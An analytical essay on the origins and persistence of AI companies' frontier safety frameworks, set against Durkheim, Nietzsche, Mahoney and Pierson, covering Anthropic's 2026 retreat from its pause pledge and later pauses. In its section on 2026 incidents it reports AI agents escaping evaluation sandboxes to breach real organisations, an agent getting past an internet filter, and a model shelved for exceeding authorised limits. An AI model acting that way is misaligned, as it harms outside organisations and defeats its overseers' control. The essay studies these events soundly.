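Politics played a smaller part at this stage. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* say that he spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder spent half of theirs. If those three months ended when the policy took effect on 19 September 2023, work on it began around mid-June. The White House announced its voluntary commitments on 21 July, and the British government asked companies for their policies in September, so neither event can have started the work. Officials may have influenced the policy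 in other ways, since Anthropic wrote in the first version that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of the ARC Evals framework and of policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States.

The models of the time were not dangerous enough to require the policy's stricter safeguards. Anthropic judged that its best model, Claude 2, showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The model could sometimes provide information about weapons that was hard to find elsewhere, but not consistently enough to be much use. Anthropic saw "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify" for the stricter level, and expected its safeguards to become binding within a year or two.

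The testing schedule shows how much the policy depended on expected growth, since Anthropic would not have needed such a schedule if it had been worried only about Claude 2. Anthropic promised to test its models each time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It also set its warning signs to trigger about sixfold growth before a model became dangerous. Amodei said at Bletchley that the computing power available was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, fourfold growth takes eight months and sixfold growth a little over ten, and better methods would shorten both periods.

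Several of Anthropic's founders, however, expected this growth three years before the company adopted its policy in 2023. In 2020 they published research showing that language models improved predictably with more computing power, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. By 2023 the company's models had come close enough to the dangerous level for a test to be worth running, and there were also governments and rivals who might pay attention to the results. Either change could explain why the company acted when it did.

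### From one framework to twelve

METR wrote in September 2023 that it was realistic to hope for more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and a few days before the Seoul summit.

The policies may have spread because companies' models were all approaching the same dangers, because companies imitated Anthropic, or because governments asked companies to publish them. Shared dangers should have led each company to act when its own models became worrying, whereas government requests should have produced batches of policies around particular dates.

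The first batch of company safety policies appeared on 27 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* attributes it to a request that technology secretary Michelle Donelan had made the month before. The Independent's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* lists the six companies as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

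Imitation and government request worked together here. The UK Government had asked companies about nine areas of safety, including "responsible capability scaling". METR's post of September 2023 mentions that Donelan had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech. The government was therefore asking about much the same idea that ARC Evals had developed and Anthropic had just adopted. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer to the British request, welcomed this and said the company had published its policy because it wanted all frontier developers to have one.

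But a request by itself achieved little. The British government listed 42 practices it thought companies should follow, and a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues found that the leading companies were not following them. Only three companies had detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had answered the government without adopting one.

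At Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This worked much better. The number of frameworks in Bengio and colleagues' count more than doubled to 12 during 2025, so at most five companies had one when the year began. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already counted 12 by March, so at least seven companies must have published theirs in about three months. METR's count was still 12 that December, although the leading models had improved a great deal by then.

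The deadline explains this pattern much better than a common need does. Seven companies with very different models are unlikely to have all become worried about them in the same few weeks, with no other company following for the rest of the year. The deadline also explains why companies with no dangerous models published frameworks. The Canadian company Cohere's framework, for example, covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but barely addresses catastrophes.

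Still, not every company that promised to publish a framework did so. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments, and 12 of the 20 members had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral of France, and two others, IBM and Samsung, that had published something narrower or more general. The commitments carried no penalty for companies that ignored them.

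Common need may still explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted before there was a deadline, since they had some of the strongest models. But both companies also employed many researchers who had worried about dangerous AI for years, and advocacy by those researchers could explain the early adoption too.

### Early, late and weak adopters

METR looked for nine elements in each framework: capability thresholds, protection of model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting release, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, oversight, and a procedure for updates. The selection below uses the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison.

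| Company | When it published | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Before the Seoul summit | 9 | None |
| Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Early 2025 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | Early 2025 | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
| xAI | Early 2025 | 6 | Conditions for halting development; tests of full abilities; testing schedule |
| Cohere | Early 2025 | 4 | All thresholds, halting conditions and testing rules |
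| Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | Not by December 2025 | – | – |

Meta is the clearest case of a late adopter. It joined the White House commitments in 2023, answered the British government that October and signed at Seoul, but published its framework about a year and a half after Anthropic. Its models were somewhat behind the best, so it had less need for a framework. Meta also released the weights of its main models, so safeguards that depend on keeping weights secret would have hurt it more than its rivals. Meta's capabilities and its interests therefore both predict the delay.

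Meta's framework contains every element METR looked for, but counting elements doesn't measure how strict a framework is. Meta bases its thresholds on whether AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If "uniquely" means compared with rival models too, a company slightly behind the leaders might never reach a threshold, because a stronger model could already provide the same help. Anthropic ruled out that comparison in 2023, writing that danger from other companies' models didn't make the same danger acceptable in its own. It said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

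xAI published at about the same time as Meta, but it wasn't late by the standard of its own capabilities. Elon Musk launched the company in 2023, and its models caught up with the leaders' only around early 2025. Its framework was weak, however. It describes the thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and lacks any condition for halting development. Musk has warned about dangerous AI for over a decade and signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the strongest models. His company's framework suggests that a founder's convictions aren't enough to produce a strict policy.

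Chinese companies provide the best test of whether capability alone leads to a framework. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and never by more than 14. If companies publish a framework once their models are about as capable as Anthropic's were in September 2023, at least one leading Chinese developer should have done so by November 2024. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the Seoul commitments, but more than a year after November 2024 none of them had published a framework. Neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not joined. G42 of Abu Dhabi and Naver of South Korea published frameworks even though their models were weaker than DeepSeek's.

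Chinese developers still appear to have considered the dangers. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek has tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but kept the results private. DeepSeek and Alibaba also signed the Chinese industry's own safety commitments in December 2024. A company may therefore test its models because it needs to know what they can do, while its government and its audience determine whether it publishes a policy. If so, growing capabilities explain the testing better than they explain the frameworks.

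### China, the EU, Britain and the United States

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure. If a country's own capabilities produced its safety institutions, we would expect the United States to have acted first and most firmly. It did act early, with the White House commitments of July 2023, but these were voluntary, and Congress still has not passed a frontier AI law.

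China had binding rules by August 2023, when its best models were well behind GPT-4. The Interim Measures require a security assessment that covers discrimination, reliability and whether the model upholds "core socialist values". A chatbot can produce politically unwelcome content long before it can help anyone build a weapon, so a government that cares most about political content has reason to regulate less capable models.

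Chinese policy began to address catastrophic risks later. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a nonbinding draft framework that mentioned weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese models had become much stronger by then, so growing capability may be part of the reason. But Chinese officials had also attended the Bletchley summit, where governments discussed the same dangers.

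The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any of these models existed. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models while negotiating the final text. When ChatGPT appeared, anyone who wanted such duties already had a bill to put them in. The EU now has binding rules for the most capable models even though no European company has built one.

Britain had no frontier model by this measure either. It also acted in 2023 but, unlike China and the EU, gave itself no new powers over developers.

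An advocate of the harm-control explanation can reply that danger crosses borders. An American model could help a terrorist in Paris, so the EU has reason to regulate models that its companies don't build. This helps explain why the EU regulates, but not why the country where the models are built has had the weakest national rules. The interest and power explanations do explain that, since American developers have more money and influence in Washington than in Brussels, and American politicians have more to lose if development slows. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is a partial exception. It passed a binding law in September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4 was released.

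### Institutions that anticipate capabilities

Those who favour a functional explanation can object that we shouldn't expect institutions to appear only after the danger does. On Cohen's account, an institution can exist because of the effect it would have. A safeguard against biological weapons works best if it is ready before a model can help make them, so the harm-control explanation predicts that a framework will appear before the danger. There is also a more general reason to act early, which is that governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. But those that act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, and Bengio and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma".

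The objection is fair, but it could excuse any founding date. So we should ask for a forecast, made at the time, of roughly when the danger would arrive, and for signs that the forecast shaped the institution. We have both for Anthropic's policy. The company wrote in September 2023 that the stricter safeguards might become relevant in a year or two, and it built its testing schedule around expected growth.

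The forecast was also roughly right about when Anthropic would have to start worrying. Anthropic put the stricter safeguards into operation in May 2025, 20 months after the forecast. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened the safeguards on new models when their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. But it's still unclear whether the danger itself had arrived, because the tests had only failed to rule it out. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that this risk was high, despite a large controlled trial.

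The case that institutions arose as capabilities grew is weaker for governments. The British government described its 2023 guidance as a response to rapid progress in AI, but it said so publicly while promoting its own summit. The United States is harder to explain this way, because its officials heard the same forecasts in 2023 and Congress did not act on them. Anthropic concluded in 2026 that government engagement with AI safety was not "happening organically as AI becomes more capable or crosses certain thresholds". This admission is more credible than most company statements about regulation, because Anthropic had hoped for the opposite when it wrote its policy.

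For a growth-serving explanation to hold, someone at Anthropic or METR must have expected in 2023 that a framework would help models advance, for example by persuading governments not to stop them. Some passages suggest that expectation. Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. METR hoped its idea would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development could continue until tests found a danger. That was attractive to a company that wanted to continue when many researchers were calling for a pause.

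However, neither document predicts that a framework would win a company permission to continue, and both accept that it might require the company to stop. METR suggested an indefinite pause if a model became capable of causing human extinction. Karnofsky recalls hoping that governments would treat the companies' practices as a minimum and add stricter rules if there was strong political support for reducing the risks. That hope suggests the policy was not meant to head off regulation, though he was writing more than two years later as an employee of Anthropic.

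METR also wrote in its post that such policies are no substitute for regulation, but it reworded that passage a month after publication, when readers complained that it gave the opposite impression. The passage is therefore poor evidence of what METR's staff thought in September. Anthropic's drafts and messages from the summer of 2023 would be much better evidence, especially any that discuss what governments or customers might do if the company had no policy.

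## What happened to safety commitments when they became costly

When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its best model was too weak to trigger the stricter safeguards, so the policy required little more than testing and staff time. Almost any explanation can account for a promise that is easy to keep. By 2026, models were strong enough for safety commitments to threaten release dates and training runs, and functional and political explanations predict different behaviour in that situation.

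### Four ways to keep an institution going

In *Path dependence in historical sociology*, Mahoney (2000) distinguishes the events that start an institution from four mechanisms that keep it going.

| Mechanism | Why the institution lasts | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated benefit | The people who could change it expect to lose more than they would gain | Its costs come to exceed its benefits |
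| Function for a system | It does something that a larger system needs | The system's needs change |
| Power | A group strong enough to defend it gains from it | That group weakens or loses interest |
| Legitimacy | People believe it is right or proper | They stop believing so |

Calculated benefit matches the interest explanation when the people calculating run a company. Function could mean either the growth-serving or the harm-control explanation, depending on whether the system served is an industry that needs to grow or a society that needs protection. Legitimacy adds another explanation, that a company might keep a promise because its staff think breaking promises is wrong, even if the promise no longer brings in money or makes anyone safer.

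Suppose a safety test delays each launch by an hour. Any of the four mechanisms could keep it in place, so we learn very little from its survival. If the test starts to take three months, a company that cares only about profit will drop it unless customers or legislators insist on it. A company that wants to prevent a disaster will keep it while the danger lasts, and one whose staff regard the test as a matter of honour may keep it even longer.

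A company may drop an expensive safeguard because it has learned that the safeguard doesn't work, rather than because of its cost, so we also have to check whether the danger has changed. Companies also react to costs they expect but haven't yet paid. Their behaviour then shows what their leaders expected, and those expectations may be wrong.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had loosened its policy in small ways before 2026. In October 2024 it began to require a full round of tests after six months of accumulated improvements to a model instead of three, according to the changelog in the policy's July 2026 version. The company said the three-month interval had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly.

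In May 2025, the month it first used its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they had to meet. The standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that the biological threat it was concerned about would come from many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model hardly affected that threat.

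The timing is suspicious, because a company has the most reason to loosen a rule just before the rule starts to constrain it. But that is also when staff first have to work out in detail what the rule is for. The growth-serving and interest explanations both predict this kind of change. The change fits the harm-control explanation only if Anthropic was right about the insiders.

The revision of February 2026 went much further.

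| Question | May 2025 (version 2.2) | February 2026 (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|
| When will Anthropic stop training? | When a model in training is at least as capable as one that needs the stricter security standard, until that standard is in place | When it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it falls short of them |
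| What if a rival is less careful? | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but would admit the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic carries out its own plans and makes no promise to follow its recommendations for the industry alone |
| What about much stronger models? | They will need higher standards, which the policy mostly leaves undefined | Anthropic sets itself public goals and recommends stronger measures to the whole industry |
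| What will it publish? | Summaries of its assessments when it deploys a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a high bar for a promised delay. It counts a model as highly capable if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Even then, a delay based on Anthropic's lead ends once the company no longer believes its lead is significant.

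The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how its escape clause widened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic put the wider clause in a footnote to the section on policy changes, while the document's first sentence still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

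The pledge was already conditional before 2026, but Anthropic then changed the default level of safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. If nobody can tell how careful the rivals are, the old rule keeps the strong safeguards in place, but the new one doesn't require them.

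### Would a pause by one company help?

Anthropic's main argument was that the world might become less safe if one careful developer paused. Suppose five developers, including Anthropic, each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If Anthropic pauses, its point disappears, so the world becomes less safe only if its pause adds more than one point to the total risk from the other four, or an average of more than a quarter of a point each.

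That could happen if the others depend on Anthropic's safety research, or if its example and lobbying restrain them. But a pause could also make the others safer. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and might have prompted governments to deal with the problem Anthropic describes. The argument is coherent, but nobody has measured either effect, so we don't know whether it is correct. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was more certain. Futurism quotes him as saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

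Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement of the change. It wrote that it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also cited a RAND report according to which the highest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is not currently achievable. Williams and Freund add that the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. Such an incentive can bias the tests that the commitment relies on.

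The sharpest objections are in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which Holden Karnofsky defended the revision. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Another argued that because Anthropic's leaders could always rewrite the policy, what really mattered was whether they thought a pause was a good idea, and the policy had never stated that condition.

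Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk management to change dramatically, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. The first commenter agreed that Karnofsky had been consistent, but his consistency doesn't answer the complaint about what other employees had said, and it would not have much comforted someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge.

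If a pause is useful only as part of collective action, as Anthropic's defence holds, the company should be campaigning hard for binding rules. Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than this argument required. But Anthropic gave $20 million that month to a group that supports AI guardrails, which weakens their criticism somewhat, although a company could also spend that much on politics for commercial reasons.

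Of the four explanations, the interest explanation best accounts for Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was giving up a promise that might have become very expensive while keeping safeguards it already knew it could afford. The growth-serving explanation predicts the same thing if it refers to Anthropic's growth, but it fits less well if it refers to the whole field's, because Anthropic said the other developers would have carried on during a pause.

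The harm-control explanation predicts that a company will tighten its commitments as its models become more dangerous. It fits the safeguards Anthropic kept, but it fits the withdrawal of the pledge only if a unilateral pause would have increased the risk from other developers by more than it reduced the risk from Anthropic's own models.

The power explanation predicts that a promise is easy to withdraw when the people who rely on it can't enforce it. They couldn't enforce this one, since Anthropic's board could approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. But that had been just as true in 2024, so it doesn't explain why the change came when it did. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* mentions tensions at the time between the company and American defence officials over safeguards. Pressure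 from those officials would more likely have changed Anthropic's rules on how the government may use its models than its rules on when to stop training them.

None of the four easily explains why Anthropic gave something in return. It promised regular risk reports, in which it must admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and it published a long account of what had gone wrong with the old policy. Mahoney's fourth mechanism, legitimacy, helps explain these concessions. Many employees and outsiders thought the pledge was right, so the company had to justify its retreat to them. Legitimacy didn't save the pledge, but it probably led Anthropic to retreat more openly and concede more than it otherwise would have.

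### OpenAI's allowance for its rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the two lower ratings, saying they had played no practical part in its work. It also added a clause that allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards.

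*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the conditions in OpenAI's clause. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's footnote from the same period didn't include the last condition, so OpenAI's clause was stricter in that respect.

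The clause could still allow standards to fall a long way. Suppose two careful developers both have safeguards at level 10, and a third releases an equally capable model with safeguards at level 3. Each careful developer could then drop to level 4. Both would still be above the third company, and each can argue that its change adds little to a risk that already exists. But two of the three models would have much weaker protection than before. The requirement not to increase overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the requirement is met.

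The clause fits the interest explanation better than the explanation that safety institutions serve the growth of the whole field. Once a rival has released a dangerous capability, the field has already advanced, whatever OpenAI does, but OpenAI's market share may depend on whether it can match the release. Under the harm-control explanation, we would expect OpenAI to respond to a rival's carelessness by strengthening its safeguards, or at least keeping them, unless weakening them made hardly any difference. The power explanation explains little here, because no outside group had a veto over the text.

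Coggins and colleagues also asked what the framework makes anyone do. They used the theory of affordances, which is about the actions an object makes possible for particular people, given what they can and want to do. They sorted the framework's passages by strength for OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee. A document *demands* or *refuses* an action if nobody can get round it, whereas it may only *request*, *encourage*, *discourage* or *allow* one.

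An analysis of the framework found that it makes requests but no demands. It requests tests of three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement), so 21 of the 24 categories in a standard catalogue of AI risks are not prioritized for testing. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, can reject its recommendations and can decide without it. The board may reverse his decisions, but the framework doesn't require it to.

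This analysis usefully shows who decides, but its main result is less informative than it sounds. One reason the researchers find no demands in the framework is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no company policy could demand anything, and Anthropic's old pledge to pause would rate no higher than OpenAI's clause about rivals. Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework encourages the release of models with medium capabilities, mainly because OpenAI had dropped the word "medium". Removing a label seems closer to allowing such releases than to encouraging them. They also rely on a May 2024 announcement to describe the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a leader of the board's safety committee, although he left the committee that September.

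Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have promised much more without inventing anything. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and that some had weakened their commitments without a clear reason. The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

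The law has also changed since these studies. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give frameworks some force, but they are small compared with the cost of delaying a leading model, and they also give companies a reason to promise less. That incentive probably doesn't explain Anthropic's revision, which came nearly two months after the law took effect, because the company keeps separate documents for its legal duties.

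### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an account of the February revision, reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggest no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Within six months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped some of their own work.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both lost control of models during testing. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured. In each case, the models were supposed to attack only practice targets but reached real ones.

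| Reported | Company | What it stopped | Restart, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training meant to prepare models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations by outside parties; riskier training environments | The environments were to stay closed for several weeks |
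| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | When OpenAI is confident that it has additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | – |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models; the start of its next pre-training | Pre-training planned for January 2027 |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks, and an environment is the simulated setting where the model attempts them. The August details come from Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and from two company posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

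Three of the explanations fit OpenAI's August pauses. A public scandal had threatened its business, another accident might have led the authorities to halt development, and its agents had shown that they could do real damage. The power explanation fits less well, because no government had ordered a pause and the Trump administration wanted light regulation.

The restart helps a little in deciding why OpenAI paused. OpenAI resumed its largest run ten days after announcing the pauses, and on 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its critical level for cyberattacks. The public version refuses advanced cyberattack requests. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. If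 OpenAI restarted because it believed the problem was under control, it was mistaken. A short, well-publicised pause is roughly what we would expect from a company trying to limit the damage to its business.

The second OpenAI pause is better evidence for harm control. The agent's escape seems to have hurt nobody, and it happened inside a training run that OpenAI could have kept private. The company still stopped far more than that run. But the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier probing of American government websites by OpenAI's agents. If that link is real, OpenAI also had reason to fear the government, and its own interests and the political threat explain the pause about as well as the danger does.

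Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. If OpenAI had done this to win public approval, it would probably have announced the decision prominently. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and few businesses would want to give it access to their records. The harm-control and interest explanations therefore both predict this decision. The growth-serving explanation predicts it only if customers' distrust would have slowed OpenAI's progress more than the delay would.

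OpenAI's framework seems to have had some effect that summer, even though it imposes no requirements. Reuters reported in early August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level, and that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. The framework may still guarantee nothing, even though OpenAI sometimes acts on it.

Anthropic's August measures are a weaker test because it probably gave up less by adopting them. It released new models on 1 and 22 September, so its main business continued. Ending the outside cyber evaluations removed a source of accidents, since evaluations had caused the breaches, but also a way to find out what the models could do. Closing the riskier training environments was closer to a real sacrifice. The harm-control explanation predicts that Anthropic would close those environments in particular, and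 the interest explanation predicts that it would choose measures that didn't affect its product launches. Both predictions were correct, and a general explanation that safety measures serve growth adds little to them.

### Support for a slower pace

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

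Leading developers' appeal for slower growth counts against the view that safety institutions exist to serve growth. The harm-control explanation predicts the appeal, especially so soon after the incidents, but so does the interest explanation. Leaders would want a joint slowdown because it would spare them the expense of racing each other and preserve their lead over everyone else, while companies that are behind should resist it. Meta's reluctance fits the interest explanation. Musk's support does not, since his company was also behind, but his endorsement on social media did not commit him to anything.

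The companies' promises are more informative than their endorsements. Each company accepted outside evaluators, who don't by themselves slow development, and left the pace of development to a future agreement. The power explanation predicts this, because nobody could yet make the companies accept more. The White House accord that followed at the end of the month also covered controls and audits, but not the pace of development.

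Anthropic's delay in November did slow it down, and no rival had promised to do the same. Kaplan had said that this kind of unilateral step would help nobody.

The harm-control explanation fits this case best. A company that believed a lone pause was useless would be unlikely to choose one, so Anthropic's leaders had presumably come to think that the danger, or the value of setting an example, was greater than in February. The 8 per cent rise in the company's shares gives the interest explanation some support, but the executives couldn't have counted on that when they chose to delay their main product. The power explanation has some support from the timing, since the announcement came less than a month after an election in which voters had shown their distrust of AI. That might explain why the company made a public gesture, but a smaller one would have been enough.

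Anthropic's policy appears to have permitted this delay without requiring it. In April the company had added a statement that it might pause in cases its commitments didn't cover, and by July it had written that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Within a year, Anthropic had given up a duty to stop and later stopped voluntarily. The interest explanation accounts for giving up the duty, since a company gains by keeping its options open. But outsiders can't rely on Anthropic to stop voluntarily again, because they can't tell in advance what it will do when a rival is closer or its investors are less patient.

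### When a slowdown counts as growth

A defender of the growth-serving explanation can call all these pauses investments. Elster objected to this kind of appeal to long-run benefits, and we can make his objection more precise by asking how large the later gain would have to be to make up for the pauses.

To recover from a six-week delay within a year, a company has to do 52 weeks' work in the remaining 46, which means working 13 per cent faster. Over five years, it needs to work only 2.4 per cent faster, and over twenty years 0.6 per cent. Nobody could detect a difference that small in the speed of AI research, so a defender who chooses a longer period makes the required gain more plausible but also impossible to check.

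The same test applies to the claim that a pause prevents a halt. Suppose the authorities would respond to another serious accident by stopping a company's work for six months, or 26 weeks. A complete stop of six weeks would then save at least as much time as it loses, on average, only if it lowered the chance of the halt by at least 23 percentage points. For a stop of two weeks, the figure is about 8 points. Just after the break-in at Hugging Face, when legislators were watching closely, 8 points may have been realistic for OpenAI, which needed a smaller reduction than that because it paused only some of its training. A 23-point reduction is much harder to believe for Anthropic in November, when no incident had just occurred.

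The claim that a slowdown serves growth would be a finding if a company had recorded before a pause how much time it expected to save, by when and how, and had then resumed work once the pause no longer seemed likely to save that time. OpenAI's August pauses might pass this test if its internal forecasts ever became public. Amodei's argument that care is the way to abundance wouldn't pass, because he gave no date by which the abundance should arrive, and no rate of progress in 2027 would prove him wrong. For now, saying that the November delay served growth makes the explanation impossible to refute.

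Those who explain the pauses as harm control should meet the same standard. OpenAI said it would resume its September work when it was confident in additional safeguards, but a company can become confident whenever it needs to. A better condition would name a test in advance, such as a set number of training runs in which outside evaluators try to lead agents past their limits and fail. If OpenAI then kept its models idle until they passed, while a rival took its customers, the delay would be very hard to explain by profit.

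## What origins do and do not reveal about effects

If a leaked memo proved that OpenAI paused its training in August 2026 purely to protect its business, we would know why the pause happened but not whether it made anyone safer. If we instead had proof that the pause had prevented another break-in, we would still know little about what OpenAI's executives had wanted. Critics and defenders of AI safety institutions often use evidence about one of these questions to settle the other. Philosophers and sociologists were already warning against this in the nineteenth century.

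### Durkheim and Nietzsche

In *Durkheim on How to Explain Society*, a chapter from his 1895 book on sociological method, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim complained that most sociologists stop explaining a practice once they have found a use for it. "To show how a fact is useful is not to explain how it originated," he wrote. For example, a government that lacks authority doesn't acquire any by needing it. Someone has to build the traditions and common spirit that authority comes from. Durkheim's rule is to look separately for a practice's cause and its function, usually starting with the cause.

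Durkheim pointed out that a practice can acquire a new use without changing much. A rule of Roman law treated a married woman's husband as the father of her children. The rule originally protected the father's property rights over his children. French law kept it in nearly the same form, but by Durkheim's time it mainly protected the children's rights, so anyone who inferred its origin from its modern use would have been wrong.

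Durkheim still thought that function mattered for persistence. A useless practice takes effort and has no benefit, so a society in which most practices were useless couldn't survive. This argument is reasonable for practices in general but weak for any particular one. For example, a company that spends billions of dollars on a model can easily afford a policy document that has no effect.

Friedrich Nietzsche made a stronger claim in 1887, in the second essay of his *Genealogy of Morals* (Standard Ebooks edition). He mocked historians who find a purpose in punishment, such as deterrence, and then assume that people invented it for that purpose. On his account, early communities treated a criminal like a defeated enemy. As communities grew stronger, penal law came to protect the criminal from the victims' anger, which is nearly the opposite use.

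Durkheim attributed the survival of some institutions to habit, but Nietzsche thought a new use shows that someone stronger has taken the institution over. This fits the power explanation, at least as an account of how institutions change. But Nietzsche applied his claim to everything that exists, and the history of punishment can't support a claim nearly that broad. Anthropic, for example, still controls the policy it wrote in 2023.

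### Why results are a poor guide to aims

The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *The Limits of Design*, an article from 2000, asked when we can explain an institution by its effects. He thinks we sometimes can, but only if conditions were favourable when people designed the institution, or if learning or competition improved it later. Pierson's *Ograniczenia planowania*, the Polish translation of the article, has an introduction in which the sociologist Bob Jessop summarises what can go wrong at the design stage:

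- Designers may do what seems proper to them, not what would work best.
- They may ignore long-term effects, especially near an election.
- They may be unable to predict the effects of what they create.
- They may not learn from mistakes, because politics has no clear measure of success comparable to profit.

Trump announced the White House accord five weeks before the midterm elections. If by 2030 its audits have made AI companies more careful, or made a few audit firms rich, neither result will be much evidence of what he wanted in 2026. Pierson's *The Path to European Integration* (1994) similarly argues that the European Community's member governments had limited control over how its institutions developed in the long run, partly because they were preoccupied with short-term concerns. It would therefore be a mistake to infer the governments' original plans from the Community's later effects.

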